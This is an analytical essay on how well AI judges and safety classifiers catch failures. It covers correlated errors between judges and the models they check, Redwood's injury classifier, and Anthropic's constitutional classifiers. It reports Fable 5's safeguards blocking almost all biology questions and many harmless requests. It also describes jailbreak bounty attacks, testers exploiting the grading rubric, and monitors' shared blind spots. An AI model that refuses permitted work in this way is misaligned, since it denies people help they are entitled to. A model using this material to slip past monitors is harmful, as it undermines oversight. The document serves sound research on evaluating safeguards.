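The ranking of the graders suggests the same difficulty. Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored highest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest. Yet when both models answered the medical questions, GPT-6.1-Sol did better, even with Qwen3.8 as the grader. Perhaps GPT-6.1-Sol is good at giving medical advice but poor at applying a rubric. It might also have been right in some cases where the physicians were wrong. The F1 score can't distinguish between these explanations.

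*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a better design for comparing people with a grader. Three senior physicians judge every item, and the researchers score each physician against the other two, with a fourth to break ties, so no physician's own label helps decide whether that physician was right. The grader is acceptable if it scores at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. That standard justifies using a grader that is roughly as good as a physician, but a grader could meet it while making more errors than most of the physicians.

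### High agreement that hid most of the faults

A study of grammar gives some of the clearest evidence against evaluating a model judge by its agreement with people. Linguists test language models on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labeled as acceptable. Some labels are wrong, meaning that native speakers don't prefer the sentence labeled acceptable. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined whether models could find those faulty pairs in place of people.

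Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs that about 20 people each had judged, and called a pair faulty if no more than half of those people chose the intended sentence. Nineteen pairs (5.5%) were faulty. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna judged every pair, first by choosing the better sentence and then by rating each sentence separately. Tang and Qu compared the models with groups of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's judgments as the reference.

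| | Agreement with majority | Faulty pairs caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Each model, choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Each model, rating sentences | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

The panel of three models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but caught only 11% of the faulty pairs. A judge that always accepted the benchmark's label would have agreed about 94.5% of the time and caught none. The panel found slightly fewer faults than two of its three members did, as expected when each member misses most of them. Adding people didn't raise the share of faults caught either, because people disagreed about those pairs, but it doubled precision because the others outvoted individual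 false alarms.

Asking for ratings instead of a choice changed how the models traded off misses against false alarms. They caught as many or nearly as many faults as one person, but mostly with lower precision. No model scored higher than one person on a measure that combines recall and precision.

The English comparison is imprecise because it included only 19 faulty pairs. The best model scored below three people, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and under the rules Tang and Qu set in advance, the result was only a "weak pass" for their hypothesis. The models did better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, of which 112 were faulty. The panel caught 39% of the faulty pairs, compared with 50% for one person, and its combined score fell between those of one person and three.

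The models' mistakes tended to fall on pairs that were hard for other language models. Ten other models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that people accepted but Gemini's ratings flagged than on pairs that both accepted. The gap was 13.4 points in Dutch. Deleting every flagged pair from a benchmark would therefore remove many sound questions that are hard for language models, and raise the models' scores.

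The correct answers in the grammar study are whatever native speakers prefer, so a model can't be right when most of them are wrong. In a safety task, such as judging dangerous chemical instructions, a model might recognise a hazard that most labelers would miss. We may therefore learn little about safety judges from the study's catch rates. But the arithmetic applies to any task in which failures are uncommon, and the problem it shows gets worse as they get rarer.

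### What agreement with people can prove

High agreement can show that a judge is a reasonable substitute for people on ordinary cases, but not that it is better than the people who supply the reference labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the same answer as the majority of annotators.

To show that a judge makes fewer errors than a human labeler, someone has to examine the outputs on which they disagree. Suppose both label the same outputs, and a more trusted reviewer settles every disagreement without knowing who gave which label. The reviewer finds 12 real failures among the disputed outputs, of which the judge had flagged 9 and the labeler the other 3. The judge therefore missed six fewer failures than the labeler. The outputs on which they agreed don't affect this difference, because the two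 were either both right or both wrong about each one. Their false alarms can be compared in the same way, by counting how many of the harmless disputed outputs each one flagged.

Such a comparison requires a large sample when failures are rare. If one output in ten thousand is a failure, the judge and the labeler would have to read at least about 120,000 outputs to produce 12 disputed failures, and a split of 9 to 3 could still be luck. Developers can get more failures to compare by planting them, as OpenAI did with bugs, but planted failures may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Comparing disagreements also leaves out any failure that both the judge and the labeler missed, as with Redwood's two labelers.

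## The view that judges share the blind spots of the models they judge

Training removes some kinds of failure more than others. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid dangerous medical advice. The training removes many of the dangerous answers the model can recognise, so those that remain will often be ones it classifies as safe, perhaps because the web pages it learned from gave an outdated dose. A judge built from the same base model learned the same dose and will probably pass the answer. The judge could grade medical advice accurately in general and still pass most of the dangerous answers this chatbot gives.

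The argument is strongest for failures that come from wrong information or a misunderstanding. But a chatbot also picks its words partly at random, so it will occasionally write something that it would label as dangerous if asked. A judge built on the same base model could catch that.

### How a small correlation hides many failures

Let p be the share of outputs on which the model fails, and q the share on which the judge gives the wrong verdict. If the two kinds of error are independent, they coincide on a share pq of all outputs. In general, the probability that the model fails and the judge errs on the same output is

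pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the error correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent. A judge that errs on a failure has missed it, so dividing the result by p gives the miss rate.

If a model fails on one output in a thousand (p = 0.001), a judge errs on one in twenty (q = 0.05), and their errors are independent, the probability that both err on the same output is pq, or 0.00005. In a million outputs, the judge would then miss 50 of the model's 1,000 failures. If their errors instead have a correlation r of 0.05, the probability rises by r√(pq(1 − p)(1 − q)), or about 0.00034, to 0.00039. The judge then misses about 394 of the 1,000 failures, or 39% instead of 5%. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, and nearly all its errors are false alarms on the 999,000 acceptable outputs.

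The same correlation raises a judge's miss rate more when failures are rarer. This table gives the miss rate of a judge that errs on 5% of all outputs.

| Error correlation | One output in 10 fails | One in 1,000 fails | One in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 19% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 39% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because most of the judge's errors occur on cases where the model didn't fail, which limits how high r can be. With one failure in a thousand, r can't exceed 0.138, and at that value the judge misses every failure. With one in ten thousand, the limit is 0.044. So a correlation of 0.4 from a task on which models err a third of the time can't be used in the formula for rare failures.

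A judge has a positive r whenever its miss rate on failures is higher than its false-alarm rate on acceptable outputs, whatever the reason, so a positive r doesn't prove that the judge and the model share a blind spot. Better evidence would be a judge that misses more of a related model's failures than of an unrelated model's, when both sets are equally hard to spot.

### The circularity argument

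Redwood's researchers ran into the problem when they tried to have a language model write snippets that would fool their injury classifier. Something had to confirm that each snippet contained an injury. In an appendix, Ziegler and colleagues argue that a language model can't be relied on to do this better than the best classifier. If it could, the researchers could somehow extract what it had learned and make that the new best classifier. They would then have the same problem finding the new classifier's mistakes.

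Redwood's researchers tried to get around this by training two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarding the language model for snippets that the two scored very differently, since at least one score had to be wrong. Often the wrong score was a false alarm, which didn't help them find missed injuries. The language model also produced snippets with too little variety, and the researchers dropped the idea without collecting rigorous data on it. Even a more successful version would have found only injuries that at least one of the classifiers caught.

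The argument shows that the best available judge can't audit itself, but not that this judge is worse than a person. It also doesn't rule out using a slow, expensive judge to label training data for a cheap one. Finally, the argument depends on how easily the information can be extracted, because a model that answers a direct question incorrectly may give the right answer after some work.

An exchange from 2022 illustrates this. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, described a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it an injury score of 0.10%. A commenter, Quintin Pope, gave the passage to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 missed the injury when he asked about it directly but found it when he had it go through the text line by line. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that it was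 unsurprising for a different model to catch a failure built to fool Redwood's classifier. Pope answered that only the prompt had changed between GPT-3's wrong and right answers. However, he tested only one passage, and he had adjusted the prompt after a more common wording gave erratic results.

### Similar mistakes on exam questions

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement reveals little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove that effect with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

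CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigned, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the real pair and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options. Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. They would agree by chance on 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 4). If they agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means agreement at the chance level and 1 is the maximum.

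Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that a company's reuse of its own models wouldn't affect the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

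Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guesses. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the chance rate.

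On Helm, when two models were both wrong, those from the same company gave the same wrong answer an estimated 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of the same accuracy. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared company added about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8.

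Some of the similarity among accurate models may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. As models improve, these cases make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so the models can appear more alike than they are. Neither study shows how much of the trend this explains, and both tested models that are now old.

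### Higher scores for similar models

A judge that shares a model's mistakes is likely to give the model's wrong answers too much credit. Earlier studies found that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges, and some leaderboards responded by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether leaving it out is enough to prevent this bias.

The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions that make sense with or without answer options, in both forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked each free-text answer right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which also raises scores, with correlations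 from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% to 41%.

The experiment doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

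Kim and colleagues show one mechanism in a simpler setup, where the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. The researchers conclude that a judge's error rates should be estimated separately for each model it evaluates. A judge's low miss rate on one chatbot's failures is therefore weak evidence about its miss rate on another's.

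Similarity also affects how much a model can learn from a judge's labels, because labels from a very similar model mostly repeat what the model already does. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models improved most on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from those of the smaller models. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

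### Panels that repeat each other's mistakes

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this by having nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Each judge was wrong on roughly 30% of the pairs, and the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39.

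Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert the judges' average correlation of 0.39 into a number of "effective votes". A panel of k judges with average correlation r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

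By the same formula, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of sentence pairs. That comparison favours people, because Kohli drew the ten labels from the same distribution of 100 answers that set the reference. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

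Averages over pairs of judges also don't measure how often the whole panel misses the same failure, which matters when failures are rare. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that pairwise correlation doesn't determine this. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of failures and any two of them both miss 2%. No failure gets past all three if each pair's shared misses are different failures, but 2% do if every pair misses the same ones. The pairwise correlation is the same in both cases, but if a single flag were enough to trigger a review, only the first panel would catch every failure.

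Current models show similar overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The paper compared them with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on material that people had already rated, such as essays and chatbot replies. On the 84 errors in which Jev had been most confident, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The researchers estimated that this figure would have been 50% if the errors were independent, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

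These overlaps undermine cascades, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second judge. The first judge's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would probably have repeated them anyway. With the inexpensive language models as the second judge, the best cascade that started with Jev was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human labels to choose the confidence threshold.

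Some of the apparent errors may be right answers. On the tasks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that, when judges give numerical scores, random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. For example, if the reference is wrong on 5% of items, two perfect judges would both appear to err on exactly those items, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 1.

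Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal a shared error. If every judge rates an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

### Ways to make the judge's errors different

The evidence suggests that using a judge from a different company does only a little to avoid shared blind spots. In Kohli's panel, the two pairs of judges from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the closest were Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, at 0.60. The choice of company mattered more on a second task, picking the better of two chatbot responses, where the difference between same-family and different-family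 pairs was 0.11.

A judge from a different company may still share an origin with the model it judges. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Perplexity built its Decider by further training an open Qwen model, partly on data labeled by an OpenAI model. Another developer's judge should still do better on failures caused by one company's faulty training data. Exam questions would not reveal those failures.

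A judge may avoid repeating a model's mistakes if it has information the model lacked. Suppose an AI agent mistakes a customer database for a test copy and deletes it. A judge that reads only the agent's account may make the same mistake, but one that can check the server's records could catch it. This remedy fits Afrin and Shihab's conclusion that shared errors can be detected only with outside evidence. The experiments above don't test it, because their judges had only the text they were judging.

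Trustworthy outside evidence can be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as independent measures of answer quality. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 on school math problems, where answers can be checked, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Extra facts also can't help when the judge already has everything it needs. For example, Redwood's text message about snow can be decoded from the snippet alone, so a classifier that passes the snippet has misread it.

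A judge might recognise a fault it would have made itself, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku that they couldn't have solved. Goel and colleagues accept that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks that are easier to check than to do, though they suspect that similarity still matters there. OpenAI's CriticGPT offers some support, since it found faults in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had called flawless, and both systems were OpenAI models of the same generation. It also caught bugs that people had inserted, but that proves little about shared blind spots because the bugs weren't the model's own mistakes.

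More reasoning did not reduce shared errors in these experiments, as it should have if checking works because it takes more thought. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models at a higher reasoning setting, and 97% of the verdicts repeated Jev's confident errors. Both results concern judgments about meaning and quality, which may have no intermediate step to verify, so the results may not apply to code or mathematics.

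The shared-blind-spot argument is weaker for deliberate acts that require skill than for errors such as an outdated dose. Redwood's classifier failed whenever it didn't understand that a passage described an injury, which dmz calls a failure of capability. But the catastrophes that most worried Redwood, such as breaking into the data center where an AI system runs and feeding its operators false information, require skill. A model can't easily do that without representing what it is doing, so a judge of similar ability would have a good chance of recognising it. The judge would still have to report what it recognised.

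**Internal activations.** A probe of the model's activations could pick up signs of a failure that its answers don't mention. The circularity argument allows for extracting information this way. If a chatbot's activations distinguish dangerous doses from safe ones while its answers don't, a probe could become the better judge. But if the chatbot learned the wrong dose, its activations may look the same as they do for a correct one, and the probe couldn't detect the error. Like any classifier, a probe would inherit its labelers' blind spots. None of these studies of correlated errors included probes.

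### From common errors to rare failures

Most of the measured correlations come from multiple-choice questions and similar tests with a fixed set of answers, on which the models were often wrong. These results make it hard to defend the assumption that two models err independently, but they don't give the value of r for a harmful output that occurs once in ten thousand cases, where an r of 0.01 and an r of 0.04 would lead to very different miss rates. A developer's safety training might also make its models' mistakes more or less similar to a competitor's on harmful requests than on exams.

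Redwood's experiment is closer to the case that matters. Its four classifiers had nine misses in total on the ordinary test set, but those misses fell on only four snippets. If each classifier had missed injuries at random, the chance of any two missing the same snippet would have been about 1%. However, three of the four snippets were borderline, so the classifiers may have agreed on a reasonable reading of them.

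The evidence from adversarial snippets depends less on those few cases. Ziegler and colleagues found that the snippets contractors wrote to fool the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. They concluded that most of the final classifier's weaknesses existed before adversarial training began. All four classifiers started from the same small language model, and the final one shared about 89% of its training snippets with the first. This overlap in weaknesses is therefore expected when a judge is closely related to the system it checks, and it may be much smaller for a judge with a different base model and different data.

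## What constitutional classifiers show

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are a useful test case because Anthropic runs them on real traffic, where such help is presumably very rare, and pays outsiders to look for ways past them. Most of their training labels come from a written rule, whereas people read and labeled the training snippets for Redwood's injury classifier.

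### Training labels that come from a rule

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of these classifiers, which was built to stop universal jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting a model that get detailed answers to almost any forbidden question in some field. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

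The process begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to forbid and what to permit. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. Its permitted list is far longer and covers school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is supposed to ignore them.

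Anthropic then generates training examples with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. This model writes questions for the items on both lists and answers them, and a second model removes accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreak formats, none of which should change the meaning or the label. Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors to reduce false alarms.

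Each synthetic example gets its label from the rule it was written to illustrate. If the model wrote an answer for an item on the forbidden list, the label is "harmful", and no person has to check it. This rules out mistakes by tired labelers. It also solves the problem of rarity, because a developer can generate thousands of examples of something that might occur once in a million real conversations.

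But the label is wrong whenever the text doesn't fit its rule, such as when the model is prompted for a dangerous answer and produces a vague one. Scattered mismatches should average out in training, like a labeler's random mistakes. However, if the model that writes the examples consistently misapplies a rule, the classifier will learn the same error, and if that model's knowledge doesn't include some danger, the classifier may never be trained on an example of it.

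Sharma and colleagues found that training on mismatched labels made their classifiers worse. They had a model search for new jailbreaks to use as training data, but the answers these jailbreaks produced often didn't address the forbidden question, so they kept only the attacks whose answers had enough in common with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question. They trained their improved classifiers without any of this data, because the "benign" examples that came with it were too close to the forbidden categories.

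Adding examples generated from the list of permitted content improved the classifiers' detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because they could then distinguish forbidden content from similar harmless content. Classifiers built from a model with no safety training did better than those built from the finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's training had taught it to treat whole subjects, such as explosives, as harmful, which conflicted with the narrower rule.

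### Scoring an answer one token at a time

The first system has two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic trained further for this job. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's answer. Users see the answer as Claude writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the output classifier has to work quickly. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

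For an answer of T tokens with label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p_t) if it is harmless. An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 when the answer is harmful and 2.3 when it is harmless. Because the sum covers every token, the classifier does best if it recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss. It discourages overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

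The system can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer stops at the second token, and the lower third estimate makes no difference. Training on the highest estimate matched this use and improved performance, but it could also make training unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blend:

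(1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far.

They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The developers chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. For longer WildChat conversations, its refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than Claude's without the classifiers. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, it could be at most 5 points higher. The false alarm rate in the published results is therefore low partly because the developers chose these limits, which also affected the miss rate.

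### The results of January 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype with very strict thresholds. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. From usage logs and the testers' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

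An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an answer from the helpful-only model. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software fault kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it. When answers had to match the full detail of a helpful-only answer, the best tester succeeded on six questions across all their reports.

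In February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025), someone got past the classifiers on all eight levels of a public challenge, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. This was not a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme on the first generation found one.

Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version that was practical to use. They trained smaller classifiers on the chemical weapons constitution and tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. Claude alone refused 14% of the attempts, and Claude with the classifiers refused 95%. Anthropic later reported that the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, which means the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is the closest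 figure to a miss rate in the 2025 results, but the researchers assembled the attacks from a list of techniques and aimed them all at the same ten questions. The rate could be quite different for real users with other questions.

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

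The classifiers raised false alarms much more often on topics near the forbidden subject. They blocked 3.4% of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. The average across all traffic is low mainly because few conversations come near the subject of chemical weapons. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink.

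In the same experiments, Sharma and colleagues compared the trained classifiers with prompted model graders. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one behind the classifiers, instructions for the same task and tested it with the instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these graders, added fewer refusals and cost less. At least for this narrow task, training on many examples of one rule helped more than using a larger model.

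### The system of January 2026

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a much cheaper system. The first change was to judge the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This "exchange classifier" cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put it in a cascade behind a cheap first judge.

In the final version, the lightweight judge is a probe. It scores each token by taking a weighted sum of Claude's activations, using learned weights. This takes almost no extra compute because Claude has already produced the activations. In training, the probe averages its score over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

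Cunningham and colleagues also changed the loss. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to something dangerous. The usual loss would push the estimate for that paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Their loss gives each token the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident flag in a harmless answer gets a large weight, and so a large penalty.

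The probe learned from the scores of another constitutional classifier, which had learned from synthetic examples. Training the probe directly on the labels of those examples worked about equally well. With either method, the labels ultimately come from the written rule.

The probe also provides some evidence that reading activations makes a judge's errors more independent of other judges' errors, even when its training data is the same. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different judges ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking was less similar to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings were to each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, but equal weights did nearly as well.

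In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verdict on that traffic is based on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1%. The company ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

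Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. Testers of the previous generation had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The questions, the rewards and the model behind the classifiers also changed between the two tests. The new system may well be harder to beat, but one vulnerability is too little data to measure how much harder.

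Failing to find universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme is also only limited evidence that none exist. Testers in the bounty on an earlier two-stage version found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The largest improvement between 2025 and 2026 was in how much compute the classifiers use.

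### Claude Fable 5 and ordinary biology questions

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a far broader biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

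In *'Access versus catastrophe'*, Constantin (2026) describes users complaining that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and some questions that are very likely harmless but lie within a safety margin. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no miss rate.

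Anthropic has since started a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. It also reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now allows people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to fire than Claude Opus 5's.

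It would be a mistake to line these figures up with the earlier ones and conclude that the classifiers got worse and then better.

| Published figure | What it measures | Forbidden subject |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused with the 2025 prototype | Weapons of mass destruction |
| 0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations | Chemical weapons |
| 0.05% | Queries flagged in one month | Weapons of mass destruction |
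| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions in which a safeguard fired, at launch | Several, including cybersecurity |
| 85% fewer | Fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks | Biology, before and after the rule changed |

A flag rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts exchanges or sessions. The "under 5%" figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement and counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges at random, it will flag something in about 1% of 20-exchange sessions and nearly 5% of 100-exchange sessions. The 85% figure is a relative change, and Anthropic has published neither the starting rate nor the final rate.

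The forbidden subject also changed, which matters more for a claim about error rates. Under a rule that blocks almost all biology, a classifier correctly flags a question about how babies are made. That flag is a mistake only by the standard of what Anthropic ultimately wanted to prevent. Ziegler wished Redwood had kept these two standards separate. Much of the 85% improvement probably came from changing the rule, although Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones.

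### A model grader decided which attacks had worked

In the 2025 and 2026 tests, a model grader used a rubric to decide whether a jailbreak had produced a dangerous answer. For the rubric, Sharma and colleagues collected five answers to each forbidden question from the helpful-only model and had a language model extract the key phrases. They merged these into one list, grouped by topic. The grader counted how many topics a tester's answer covered. In the bounty programme, an answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as the average helpful-only answer.

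Under the grading rubric, an answer could earn points for length or for technical detail that was related to the question but didn't help carry out the forbidden task. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the rubric, and that the weakest component "appeared to be the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves".

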